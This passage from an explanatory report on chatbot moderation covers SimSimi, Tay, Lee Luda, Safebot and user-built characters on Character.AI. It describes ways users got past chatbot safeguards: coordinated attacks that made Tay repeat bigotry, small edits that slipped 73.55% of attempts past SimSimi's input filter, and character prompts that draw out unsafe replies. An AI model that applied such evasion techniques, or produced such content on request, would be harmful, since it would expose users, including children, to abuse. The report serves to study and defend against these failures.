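Most new chatbots generate their replies, but businesses still use scripts where they want to know exactly what the bot will say. *Profanity*, an undated help page from the chatbot company Ingenious AI, describes a word filter that checks the messages going into and out of a language model. If the filter finds profanity in the user's message, the chatbot does not send the message to the model. If it finds profanity in the model's reply, the chatbot discards the reply. In both cases the operator can have the chatbot respond with a scripted passage, which a manager or lawyer can check beforehand.

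Keyword lists are also still used. ServiceNow, which sells software for business support desks, compares each message with lists of allowed and forbidden keywords before it runs a model-based check. A company can block a word its managers dislike, or allow a film title that contains a forbidden word. Strikes have become a standard product feature. According to Proto's *Banning*, another undated help page, the operator sets the length of a ban by the number of previous offenses, from a few minutes to forever.

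Kuki is still the best-known bot whose conversation is largely hand-written. Its botmaster has to keep reading what people type to it, a job that Wallace had turned into a routine for ALICE.

### The botmaster as editor

ALICE logs the inputs that matched only a pattern with a wildcard, meaning it had no specific reply for them. In the next step, which Wallace calls Targeting, the software proposes a new pattern, usually the old one with one more of the user's words added, and the botmaster writes a reply for it, skips it or deletes it. The most common inputs come first. This is practical because people repeat themselves a great deal. Wallace found that about 2,000 words accounted for 95% of the first words that users typed to ALICE.

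Wallace (2013) later built a faster tool, the Category Browser, which also helps the botmaster extend the filter. The program reads the logs, groups sentences that begin alike and shows the botmaster up to seven examples of each group. The botmaster can type a reply or press a letter: "p" for inappropriate or pornographic, "i" for an insult or "f" for foul language. If the botmaster presses a letter, the program creates a category that redirects all such inputs to a stock reply for that kind of abuse. This filter reflects what the bot's users type, which a downloaded list of swear words may not.

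In tests, Wallace created six new categories a minute, compared with less than one using the older tools. That leaves ten seconds for each decision, and a hasty decision can affect sentences the botmaster has not seen. In his demonstration, the program proposed the pattern "DO NOT BE A \*", and all six examples it displayed contained an insult. Wallace gave the pattern a good-natured reply, "OK I’ll try not to do it too much." If he had marked it as an insult, the bot would have treated "Do not be a stranger" as abuse.

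The botmaster also edits other people's writing. More than 500 volunteers contributed to ALICE. Many of them worked on the software, so it is unclear how many wrote replies, but Wallace may not have written all 41,000 categories himself. His foundation gives the categories away with the software, and Marietto and colleagues note that developers have built other chatbots on ALICE. Anyone who launches such a bot is operating one with thousands of replies that strangers wrote, and may know those replies no better than Microsoft knew those of its Santa chatbot.

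Wallace was willing to accept text from volunteers because an editor could check it. He did not want ALICE to learn directly from its users because he considered them "simply too untrustworthy" in the facts they would teach it. Long before Tay, he wrote that many of them deliberately try to sabotage the bot with false information, and he compared a bot that learns without supervision to a child left to pick up language on the street. In the 2014 draft he summed up the choice as "Creative writing vs. deleting garbage". The botmaster can write the replies, or let users supply them and spend the time removing nonsense.

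The same draft nevertheless includes a tag called learnf, which lets a bot save a new category during one user's conversation and use it with everyone else. Kuki's operator has a human supervisor approve anything of this kind before the public sees it, but AIML does not require this.

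## Replies taught by users

SimSimi, Cleverbot, Tay and the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda all did what Wallace warned against. They answered the public with replies that other people had typed, without a botmaster choosing them one by one. SimSimi's users teach it on purpose, while Cleverbot and Lee Luda reused lines from stored conversations, whose authors were not trying to teach a chatbot. Tay learned from messages that people sent it on Twitter.

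A person writes a taught reply, just as with a scripted one, and the bot only has to find it. But its author is usually anonymous, has no obligation to the company, and may have written it to see how offensive the bot could get.

### How SimSimi learns

*Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* (Song, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the best account of SimSimi, and one of its authors works for the company. The bot compares each message with the pairs of messages and replies that users have taught it, using text similarity and a numerical representation of the context, and returns the reply that seems to fit best. The company has collected 141.6 million such pairs and runs the service in 81 languages.

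SimSimi matches messages loosely, so it can give one taught reply to many different messages. Suppose someone teaches it to answer "What are the people next door like?" with "Thieves, all of them." A user who later writes "Tell me about the neighbors" may get the same answer, although nobody taught the bot a reply to that sentence. Loose matching spares users from teaching every wording, but it also spreads a bad reply further than its author could have planned.

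In late 2016, The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* found most of what SimSimi said extremely rude or even racist. That was one writer's experience, and a writer looking for a story may ask leading questions. But users in Thailand had already taught the bot to swear and to criticize leading politicians, and Thailand banned the app in 2012 amid threats of prosecution.

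### Children's names in Ireland

In 2017, pupils in Ireland bullied classmates by teaching the chatbot SimSimi insults about them. Anyone who then mentioned a classmate's name to SimSimi could get the insult back, with no sign of who had written it. The app had become the most downloaded in the country, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*, and people were typing in their own names to see what others had said about them.

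The Journal spoke to a mother who had searched for her teenage daughter's name and found what she called "vile, vile comments". She checked her daughter's phone and was relieved that the girl had never installed the app. But deleting or avoiding the app did not remove the stored replies, and the girl's classmates could still read them. When the mother complained, SimSimi told her she would have to wait 15 days for action. She could erase some of the pairs herself, but beyond a limit each deletion cost a dollar.

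A blocklist would not have helped much with SimSimi in Ireland, because an insult about a particular girl can consist entirely of ordinary words, and no operator can list the names of all the children in the country. The app stores rated SimSimi for ages 16 and up, but a teachers' union said that some primary school pupils were using it. After parents, students and schools protested, the company suspended the chatbot throughout Ireland. It then answered every message from Irish users with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while."

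A year later the company suspended SimSimi in Brazil, where people accused the bot of sexual language, bullying and death threats. It was popular with children there too. The developer called the suspension inevitable because of the harm the app had recently done in the country. Suspending the app in a whole country is effective, but it also ends harmless conversations and leaves the stored pairs in place.

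### Boyfriend Maker and the shared engine

Taught replies can also turn up in another company's product. Boyfriend Maker, a game by the Japanese studio 36 You Games, let players dress a virtual boyfriend and chat with him. The chat engine came from SimSimi's makers. All the boyfriends in a given language shared it, and it could use what it learned from one player in conversations with others.

In November 2012 Apple removed the game, which was rated 4+, from its App Store after reports that the boyfriends referred to violent sexual acts and pedophilia. One player asked what kind of wedding cake the couple would have and received a crude sexual fantasy in reply. Such lines probably came from the shared engine, though nobody outside the companies can trace a particular one.

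Players would naturally blame the studio for what the boyfriends said, because it operated the game. But the studio had probably written none of the offending lines, and some of the people who wrote them may never have heard of the game. A reply that one SimSimi user typed to amuse teenagers can reach a small child through an app that somebody else rated suitable for her. The studio released a tamer version, Boyfriend Plus, in April 2013.

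### One taught pair in four

SimSimi asks its users to teach the chatbot and to check what others have taught it. The app shows a user five sentences and asks which are offensive under the company's rules. The company already knows the right answers for two of the five, and the server rejects the work of anyone who gets these wrong. Ten people label each sentence. Users who complete the task earn credit to spend in the app.

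Song and colleagues used these labels to examine 40,152 English pairs from 2019 to 2021. They scored each pair by how many of its ten labelers found it inoffensive and used five as the cutoff. By this measure, 25.38% of the pairs, or about 10,200, were offensive. At that rate, the whole database would contain about 36 million offensive pairs, but the English sample may not be typical of the other 80 languages.

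SimSimi's labelers object to insults and sexual remarks as well as hate speech, so the figure is not a rate of hate speech alone. Song and colleagues sorted stretches of live conversation with the bot by topic and found that 47.9% were about sex and 9.8% about food, with politics far down the list.

The figure may also be too low. With a threshold of five, a pair counts as normal even if three or four of the ten labelers object to it. This is a sensible way to discount an occasional oversensitive labeler, but it works badly for remarks that demean a small minority, because members of that minority will usually be outnumbered among the labelers too.

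SimSimi also has an input filter, which answers forbidden messages with a stock refusal such as "I will not answer that sentence." To measure how well the filter worked, Song and colleagues examined 6,254,261 live exchanges and found 319,059 refusals, about 5.1% of the total. They then checked the next three messages from each refused user, and counted a message as an attempt to get round the filter if it differed from the refused one by fewer than three single-character changes. They found 26,930 attempts, of which 73.55% succeeded.

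An attempt counted as successful if the bot gave an ordinary answer instead of a refusal, so the answer itself may have been harmless. Some of these users may also have been correcting a typing error. Still, nearly three out of four small changes got past the filter, so it mostly stops people who accept the first refusal. Most people do accept it, since only 8.4% of refusals led to such a change.

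Song and colleagues built a classifier to handle altered words. During training they hid random words in each sentence, so the program had to learn to judge it from the rest. They trained it on Wikipedia comments and tested it on SimSimi's taught pairs, where it agreed with the labelers 74.4% of the time. Calling every pair acceptable would have scored 74.6%, because about three quarters of the pairs are acceptable.

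The classifier is still more useful than the other program because it catches many offensive pairs, while the other would catch none. But the comparison shows that it also makes many mistakes. It did avoid some false positives that rival classifiers produced, such as flagging an innocent question about the Korean pop group Black Pink, apparently because of the word "black".

### Lines from other people's conversations

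Cleverbot takes its replies from what earlier visitors typed, not from lessons. Suppose the bot asks a visitor, "Do you like your neighbors?" and he types, "No, they should go back where they came from." If another visitor later asks Cleverbot the same question, it may repeat that answer.

Users who teach SimSimi replies know that strangers will read them. The Cleverbot visitor thought he was answering a machine, so he had no reason to consider whether his reply was fit for anyone else. His reply made some sense as a statement about his own street, but when Cleverbot repeats it, it becomes a general opinion about foreigners. Cleverbot's operator publicly warns visitors about inappropriate replies, so it evidently does not expect its checks to catch them all.

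Scatter Lab, a company in Seoul, took the same method much further with Lee Luda, a chatbot it released on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 in the character of a 20-year-old student. The bot attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. Many of them found it remarkably natural, because Scatter Lab had real conversations to draw on. The company also ran Science of Love, an app that gave dating advice to people who submitted excerpts of their chats on KakaoTalk, South Korea's popular messaging service. Kim (2021) reports that people in Korea had downloaded the app 2.3 million times.

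South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission later found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion chat messages from 600,000 people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The company also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database from which Luda's replies were drawn, so users were reading sentences that young women had written in private. The other person in each chat may never have installed the app.

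Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* quotes Scatter Lab as saying that it filtered discriminatory terms whenever it found them during beta testing, before launch. Yet Luda called Black people creepy when a user asked about them. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* (2021) reports that when a user mentioned lesbians, Luda replied, "I really hate them. They look disgusting and it’s creepy."

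That reply names no group and contains no slur. An output filter that checked it alone could not determine whether it referred to lesbians or to spiders, and the woman who first typed it quite possibly meant spiders. Reusing a line in a new conversation can turn an innocent remark into a bigoted one. To catch this, a filter has to check the reply together with the question, and a list of forbidden words is little use for that. According to Asia Economy, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, conceded on January 8, 2021, that keywords could not block every inappropriate conversation. The company suspended Luda three days later.

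Some users tried to make Luda say discriminatory things, and DW describes the chatbot as "effectively hijacked by users". But the regulator traced Luda's stored replies to KakaoTalk, so these users were prompting it to give replies that Scatter Lab had put there. This puts Scatter Lab in a weaker position than SimSimi, which can at least point to the account that taught an offending reply.

Luda also gave away personal information. Kim reports that its answers included names, addresses and bank account numbers. Scatter Lab said it had removed names, email addresses and all numbers, but the commission found that the company had taken no steps to delete or encrypt such details in the messages it used for training.

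In April 2021 the commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. Scatter Lab had to pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900 at the time, which Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, breaks down into a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million. The company argued that the mention of "new service development" in its privacy policies covered Luda. The commission disagreed, because users who logged in for dating advice could not have expected a chatbot to later repeat their messages. It also found that the company had collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent and had kept the data of people who had closed their accounts.

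All eight violations concerned personal data. The remarks about lesbians and Black people brought the case to public attention, but the commission punished Scatter Lab for how it had obtained and handled the messages. Some of the people who wrote the messages also sued. According to Hogan Lovells' *South Korea*, a Seoul court ruled in June 2025 that the company had not obtained meaningful consent, and rejected its argument that training the bot counted as scientific research. The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won (about $73 to $290), and Scatter Lab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

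### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and took it down 16 hours later. The company's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes its precautions before the launch, including extensive filtering, studies with varied groups of users and stress tests under a range of conditions. Tay had safe, prepared answers on some sensitive subjects, including Eric Garner, a black man whom a New York police officer had killed. Microsoft also had experience with XiaoIce, a similar bot that about 40 million people in China were using.

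Much of the damage came from users telling Tay to repeat after them, which led it to post their words under its own name. This requires no learning and resembles the AIML templates that copy the user's words, except that Tay publicly repeated whole sentences of the user's choosing. Microsoft has never made clear whether it built this ability in or Tay acquired it.

Other replies are harder to explain. When a user asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered, "It was made up," though nobody had dictated that sentence in the same exchange. Tay added its conversations to the database it drew replies from, so a few hours of concentrated abuse could affect what it said to people who had taken no part.

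Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. It also admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". It accepted blame only for its lack of foresight and attributed the malice to the attackers. Microsoft still accepted more responsibility than SimSimi did in its notice, which mostly points to the users who taught the bot.

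Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. A week later it accidentally put the bot online during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeatedly telling people that they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft took it down again and never brought it back.

### What it would cost to read everything

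The obvious remedy is to have a person read each taught reply before the bot uses it. At ten seconds a pair, roughly the pace Wallace reached with his Category Browser, reviewing SimSimi's 141.6 million pairs would take about 393,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 220 people at 1,800 hours each. At an assumed $15 an hour, this would cost about $5.9 million, excluding the added cost of managers and of reviewers who could read all 81 languages.

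SimSimi collects ten labels per sentence, which takes far more time. At the same pace, ten people reading each pair would spend about 3.9 million hours on the whole database. Two in five sentences they see are tests, which brings the total to about 6.6 million hours. The company can consider this only because it pays its labelers in app credit. Even so, Song and colleagues report that more than 100 million sentences have no label.

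Checking every post before it goes out is more practical for a bot with a smaller output. Tay posted more than 96,000 times in its 16 hours, or about 100 times a minute. At ten seconds per post, reading them all would have taken 267 hours, so about 17 people working the full 16 hours could have kept up. Microsoft could easily have afforded them. Waiting a few seconds for approval of each post would have made Tay seem slower and less like a teenager, but a reviewer would have been very unlikely to approve the post about the Holocaust.

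An operator can also save time by reading the most frequently used replies first, as Wallace did with ALICE's inputs. A small experiment in Chkroun and Azaria's *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* (2021) suggests how much time this might save. The first four people to teach the chatbot gave it 22 replies, which it used 314 times, while most later replies were used much less. But some of the cruelest replies are rarely used. Only a few classmates will ever ask SimSimi about a particular Irish girl, so an operator would reach the insults about her late.

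### Private until somebody approves

Kuki, formerly Mitsuku, avoids most of the work of reviewing what users teach it, because its supervisor has to approve a lesson only before other users hear it. If a user says that her dog is called Biscuit, the bot can ask her about Biscuit the next day without anyone's approval. If another user teaches it that immigrants are criminals, it can repeat this only to him. A coordinated group therefore gains little, since each member affects only the replies he gets himself.

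The supervisor's workload now depends on how many lessons the company wants to share. At ten seconds a lesson, one person could check 2,880 in an eight-hour day. The company can keep most lessons private permanently, since most of what people tell a bot about their dogs, jobs and moods is useless to strangers.

A bot learns slowly if an employee must approve each reply that users teach it. SimSimi could never have gathered 141.6 million pairs that way. Showing a taught reply only to the user who taught it doesn't prevent embarrassment, because that user can teach the bot a racist sentence, get it to repeat the sentence and publish a screenshot. People who see the screenshot will not know who supplied the words.

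### Safebot

Chkroun and Azaria tried to keep the speed of open teaching while relying on users to catch offensive replies. Their chatbot, Safebot, starts with no replies. When it has no suitable answer, it tells the user and asks what it should have said. It learns only from these explicit lessons, so an insult in ordinary chat doesn't become a reply, as it could with Cleverbot.

Safebot compares sentences by meaning. The Universal Sentence Encoder turns each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, and Safebot measures the distance between two lists, where zero means the sentences match perfectly. "Do you have hobbies?" and "Are there any hobbies that you enjoy?" are 0.17 apart, while "Do you have hobbies?" and "Any plans for tonight?" are 0.67 apart. After some trials, Chkroun and Azaria set the limit for a match at 0.3. If the nearest stored sentence is further away than that, Safebot asks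 the user to teach it a reply.

Policing happens in the course of the conversation. Safebot has a list of 441 ways to object, which 50 people recruited online had suggested and three judges had checked. If a user responds to a reply with something close to one of these, such as "Watch your language!", the following happens:

1. Safebot asks whether its reply really was wrong and, if so, whether it was offensive or merely unrelated.
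2. It deletes an unrelated reply. It moves an offensive one to a separate collection of malicious replies and puts a mark against the user who taught it.
3. It invites the person who objected to teach it a better reply.
4. When anyone teaches a new reply, Safebot looks for the most similar reply it already has. If that one is in the malicious collection, it refuses the lesson and tells the user why.

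Every offensive reply that users catch therefore helps the bot recognize the next one, even in different words, which a blocklist can't do.

Malicious users could object to good replies until the bot had no replies left, an obvious weakness that Chkroun and Azaria had already raised in *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2018). The 2021 version has several guards against this. Each reply gains a point whenever Safebot uses it without complaint and loses ten when somebody objects, and the bot investigates only when the count reaches zero. A reply with 30 points would therefore be investigated after three objections in a row. Only the first reply that a given user flags goes into the malicious collection, so one person can't fill it with innocent sentences.

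Safebot also penalizes users who teach it malicious replies. It deletes everything a user has taught once others have marked two of that user's replies as malicious (elsewhere the paper gives the number as three). A user who tries three times to teach replies that Safebot classifies as malicious loses the right to teach.

The points also protect bad replies. A racist joke that 30 users laughed at has the same 30 points as a friendly greeting, and the first person it hurts can't remove it alone. Safebot also checks each new reply without the question it answers, so it would probably accept "Yes, I agree" as harmless even if the user had just proposed that some group should lose the right to vote.

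### What the experiment found

The 2018 pilot had four participants. One taught the bot 15 ordinary exchanges, and another taught it 52, most of them offensive. A third objected to the offensive ones she came across, which she enjoyed doing, and spoke of having "a mission". The fourth then tried to teach the bot two offensive replies, and it rejected one.

The 2021 experiment had 192 participants. The first 93 talked to a version without the policing, which Chkroun and Azaria called the reckless-bot. Safebot and the reckless-bot then continued from the same 564 taught pairs. Of the remaining participants, 52 talked to Safebot and 47 to the reckless-bot. All of them rated their bot on a scale from 1 to 7.

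| Statement | Safebot | Reckless-bot |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction was interesting | 5.40 | 4.79 |
| The interaction was enjoyable | 5.35 | 4.72 |
| The chatbot used offending, spiteful language or hate speech | 2.11 | 1.74 |

People liked Safebot better than the reckless-bot, by statistically significant margins. Safebot did slightly worse on the question about offensiveness, which the policing was meant to reduce, but that difference could easily be chance. Chkroun and Azaria suggest that Safebot's users spent more time discussing each offensive reply and so remembered it better, which is plausible but untested. They also found that Safebot became less offensive during the experiment while the reckless-bot became more offensive.

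The main difficulty was that only 16 of the 192 participants were nasty, although the instructions invited them to be. Safebot's users correctly marked nine replies as offensive and five as unrelated, and the bot deleted everything that two of its teachers had taught it. The experiment shows that ordinary people can flag and replace bad replies in conversation, but not that Safebot would withstand a large group of users working together, as Tay's did.

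### Comparing the remedies

Scatter Lab took the most drastic approach and stopped reusing human sentences. Its chatbot Luda returned in October 2022 with a language model that composes replies, a program that detects abuse, and penalties for abusive users. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that 99.56% of the replies in a random sample were safe, against the company's target of 99%. At that rate, someone who receives 300 replies would still see about one unsafe one. Because the model generates the replies, the company also has no author to warn or ban for an unsafe one.

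| Remedy | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read every pair | About 393,000 hours for SimSimi's database | Replies that become offensive when the bot matches them to a different question |
| Ten users label every pair | About 3.9 million hours of users' time, without the test sentences | Remarks that offend a minority of the labelers |
| Lessons stay private until a supervisor approves them | Staff time for each shared lesson, and slower learning | Replies that a user teaches the bot in order to publish them |
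| Users flag replies, as with Safebot | Little staff time, but somebody has to read each bad reply first | Replies that nobody objects to |
| A language model composes every reply | Building, running and testing the model | Offensive replies that the model produces itself |

Keeping taught replies private until they are approved gives other users the best protection, and it would have prevented most of what happened in Ireland. A pupil could still have taught SimSimi an insult about a classmate, but only that pupil would have seen it. Safebot would have done much less for the girl being insulted, because it depends on someone in the conversation objecting, and the children asking about her often found the answers funny. She had never installed the app, so she could not have flagged anything herself.

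Chkroun and Azaria have also considered letting users share what they teach the chatbot only with friends, partly because people from different backgrounds find different things offensive. This would keep families from hearing racist replies taught by strangers. But in a school, the friends sharing lessons may also be the children spreading insults.

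## Characters written by users

SimSimi users had to type any insult they wanted strangers to read. On Character.AI, Chai, JanitorAI or Poe, a user can instead describe a character who is rude to everyone, and the platform's language model will write each person who starts a chat new insults, most of which the character's creator never sees.

### Who writes which words

On Character.AI, a user can give a character a name, a short description for the listings, a greeting that opens every chat, a longer description of up to 500 letters, and a definition of up to 32,000, which can include sample dialogue. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected about three million characters from the site between July 2024 and January 2025. Only 33% had a long description and 4% had a definition. The 4% could be too low because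 some users may have hidden their definitions, but many characters seem to consist of little more than a name and a greeting.

Each time a user sends a message, the platform gives the model the text written by the character's author, the conversation so far and some instructions of its own, which users rarely see. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* that the companion app Nomi gave every companion a hidden instruction to reject child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm.

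Suppose an author creates Otto, an old lighthouse keeper. She describes him as gruff and tired of visitors, and writes the greeting "Wipe your boots. What do you want?" The platform adds an instruction to stay in character. When a visitor asks to see the lamp, the model answers, "You can see it from the beach like everybody else." The author wrote the greeting and the visitor wrote the request, but the model generated Otto's answer.

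Chai users can change a character's personality in the middle of a chat and edit its messages, according to *Chai AI*, eSafety's guide for families. A hateful line in a screenshot from Chai may therefore come from the greeting written by the character's author, from the model, or from the person who took the screenshot.

### Why a clean description is not enough

Otto is described as a gruff man who is tired of visitors, and that description would pass almost any filter. But suppose a visitor tells him that a ferry full of people from a particular country has just landed, and asks what he thinks of them. An insult would be in character, and it may be aimed at the whole nationality. It would result from combining the author's description, which never mentions a nationality, with the visitor's ordinary question, and the platform had only the description to check.

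Some characters need no description of their views. If an author names a character after Adolf Hitler and writes only a polite greeting, the model can supply the views from what it learned about Hitler in training.

The text shown to the public may also differ from what the model receives. The user guide for Storychat, another character service, warns authors that the model never receives the public bio. An author could therefore put a friendly bio on a character whose hidden description calls for bigotry. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, reports a similar mismatch, in which some characters had bios that promised "suicide prevention" but drew users into role-plays that romanticized suicide.

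### Checks before anyone else chats

Cantina, a social app where people bring characters into group chats, checks what authors write about their characters, according to its *Building an AI Bot*. The app rejects banned words in descriptions of a character's appearance and runs classifiers over the whole description. For the character's personality, Cantina uses scans and human reviewers, and may ask the author to make changes. Its stated aim is to prevent content likely to cause harm offline, which could allow a good deal of politely worded bigotry. Cantina doesn't say whether a person reads every personality or only those that a scan picks out.

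An automatic scan will find a slur in a description and probably an open call for hatred, but it can miss a notorious name in an unusual spelling. *Character Flaws*, by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, describes characters based on Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accused of killing a health insurance executive. Their creators often altered his name and identified him by his picture, which a human reviewer would recognize.

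Human review of user-written characters would take far less time than review of SimSimi's taught pairs. At 30 seconds each, the three million characters that Lee and Joseph collected would take about 25,000 hours to read, or a year's work for 14 people. The longest definitions might take 20 minutes each, but few users seem to write them.

A reviewer can't read conversations that haven't happened yet, so Otto would still get through. But some characters are easy to judge from their descriptions alone. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a test by Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws. On Character.AI, he chatted with a character whose author had described it as a senior ISIS commander. It glorified the group and tried to recruit him. Hall then made a short-lived Osama bin Laden character, which was just as open about its beliefs.

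### Checks once people are chatting

Labels and age limits control who encounters a character but not what it says. JanitorAI requires tags on characters that center on discrimination, and many platforms let users hide adult characters from their listings. These measures depend on authors labeling their characters honestly and on the model behaving as labeled. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) tested characters that were not supposed to produce adult content by asking them questions meant to elicit it. On average, 46% of the answers were unsafe.

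An output filter could catch Otto's insult, though it might also block a villain's speech in a story. It misses hatred in the user's messages. Graphika found a dozen characters that portrayed Black or Jewish people as dehumanizing stereotypes, apparently so that users could abuse them. At least three impersonated George Floyd, the Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020. Such a character may never say anything hateful, so the platform has to check what the user writes too.

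Checking one line at a time can also miss a gradual change. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested ten chatbots and companions with prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and coded about 1,800 responses. Among mainstream systems, the average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as conversations went on, and companions were riskier than general chatbots. The riskier responses more often validated a conspiracy theory than called for violence. The rise is modest, however, and the researchers tested whole products, not individual characters written by users.

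Users report a character only if they object to it, and someone who searches for a Hitler character is unlikely to complain about finding one. If only the author can see a private character, nobody else can report it, though the platform still stores the text and can scan it. Keeping a character private protects strangers, much as Kuki's private lessons do, but it doesn't protect an author who spends every evening with a character that agrees with his views on immigrants.

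When a platform removes a character, the author can write it again. Chub AI lets users download many characters as files, so copies can remain on other people's computers. Chai told eSafety that when its classifiers flag a character as inappropriate for children, it removes the character from the public feed and the default search. This makes the character harder to find but doesn't delete it.

### What four companies told Australia's regulator

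In October 2025 eSafety required Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to explain how they had protected children between July and September, and it published their answers in March 2026. The notices carried the threat of civil penalties, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, but eSafety ran no technical tests of its own. It asked about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and pornography, not hate speech, but the answers still show how much checking each company did.

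The last two columns give the share of each company's models that had no check for new child sexual abuse material. They leave out models for which eSafety thought such a check unnecessary.

| Service | Safety staff | No check on users' messages | No check on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 0% | 0% |
| Chai | 6.5 | 22% | 11% |
| Chub AI | 0 | 44% | 89% |
| Nomi | 0 | 33% | 50% |

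Chub AI had no output filter on any model. It told eSafety that it relied on choosing models it believed were less likely to generate adult content. Since it didn't check replies for child abuse, it probably didn't check them for racism either.

Nomi had seven employees, none of whom worked solely on safety, and didn't let users share their characters. Character.AI had a staff of 37, including 16 moderators. It had more than 20 million monthly users in late 2024, or over a million for each moderator. In the three months that eSafety examined, Character.AI confirmed about 5,300 user reports on the three subjects. That is a small number for such a large site, which suggests that moderators learn of only a fraction of the problem through reports.

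### How many hateful characters there are

Graphika searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for harmful characters that were active on January 31, 2025. It found more than 10,000 that presented minors in a sexualized way, nearly all of them on Chub AI. No platform had more than 50 hateful or violent extremist characters. These included six versions of Hitler, several mass shooters, cartoon versions of the Third Reich and a Nazi version of Taylor Swift.

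The difference seems to come partly from how people organize. Those who build sexual characters share techniques on forums, take commissions and hold weekly competitions. Graphika found that individuals wrote most of the characters intended purely to repeat extremist ideas.

Graphika's count of hateful characters is probably too low. It entered a sample of keywords into the platforms' search engines, which would miss private characters, respelled names and bigoted characters whose descriptions contain none of the keywords. Graphika also estimated the platforms' catalogs at tens or hundreds of thousands of characters, whereas Lee and Joseph collected three million from Character.AI alone. Fifty out of three million is one in 60,000, which could mean hateful characters are extremely rare or that a keyword search is a poor way to find them.

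Later reports give more examples but no better count. In December 2025 the Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors extremists, described custom AIs with names such as "Fuhrer AI" that imitate Hitler and promote his ideology, according to The Algemeiner's *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (2025).

### How ordinary characters answer

On each of 16 platforms, Wei and colleagues tested the 100 most popular characters and 100 others chosen at random, without seeking out hateful ones. They divided 5,000 questions among the characters in each group, so that each character answered 50, and started a new chat for each question. A program scored the answers from 1 to 5 and counted scores of 3 or higher as unsafe.

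On average, 65.1% of the characters' answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models that received the same questions. The worst platform, Joyland, reached about 80%, and the best, LoveScape, just under 39%. For questions about unfair representation, the category closest to discrimination, the unsafe rate was close to zero for the general models and about 60% for the typical platform. Toxic answers to questions that weren't about toxicity were also proportionally more than twice as common on the character platforms.

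Wei and colleagues chose the hardest questions in an existing safety test, so these figures don't mean that two out of three ordinary messages get a harmful reply. A fictional crook who explains his crimes also counts as unsafe, even if the user wanted a crook, and they acknowledge that a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth. But the general models faced the same questions, so the gap between the two groups is real. Wei and colleagues suspect that platforms weaken a model's safeguards when they train it to stay in character and to talk more freely about sex.

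They also trained a program to pick out less safe characters from features such as occupation and personality. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that rewards both catching unsafe characters and leaving safe ones alone. A platform could use such a program to decide which characters a person should test before the site recommends them. It might pick out Otto, whom a blocklist would let through.

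### Few characters, many conversations

A count of characters gives an unused character the same weight as one that millions use. In Lee and Joseph's collection, 1.6% of the characters accounted for more than 80% of all interactions, while the median character had 373. Fifty hateful characters with 373 interactions each would have about 18,700 in total, and a single popular one could easily exceed that. Futurism, a technology news site, found that some Character.AI characters based on real mass killers had hundreds of thousands of views.

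Conversely, fifty hateful characters may have had almost no visitors, and Graphika did not add up their chats. Platforms could easily settle the matter by publishing how many conversations users had with each character before moderators removed it for hate. Many platforms already display how often people have used each character.

Wei and colleagues found that popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of them. Users seem to enjoy being insulted. "Alice the Bully", who greets visitors with "Get out of my way, you dweeb," had 259 million chats when Lee and Joseph collected their data, the fourth-highest total on their list.

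eSafety approached exposure from the user's side in a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. Of those who had ever used an AI companion or assistant, 3% said that one had made an offensive, mean or unfair remark about their race, religion, sex, disability or a similar trait. Nationally, this would be about 60,000 children. Many of the remarks may have come from general assistants, since only 8% of the children surveyed had ever used a companion.

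### What the platforms changed

Most of the changes since then concern who can use the services. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025 and introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026. Chai stopped offering free access there in March. Chub AI blocked Australian users completely on October 1, 2025. Before that, it showed Australians who searched for some companions a notice that the law restricted the content, along with advice on how to get around the restriction.

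When a platform bars children, its characters remain available to adults. In March 2026, Futurism reported that Character.AI still hosted characters based on mass shooters, more than a year after the news site first wrote about them.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court will consider the sale on December 7 and 8. Existing users will keep their characters and chat histories, but the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. In the announcement, Character.AI doesn't specify whether that data includes the public characters those users wrote.

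## Filtering replies that a language model generates

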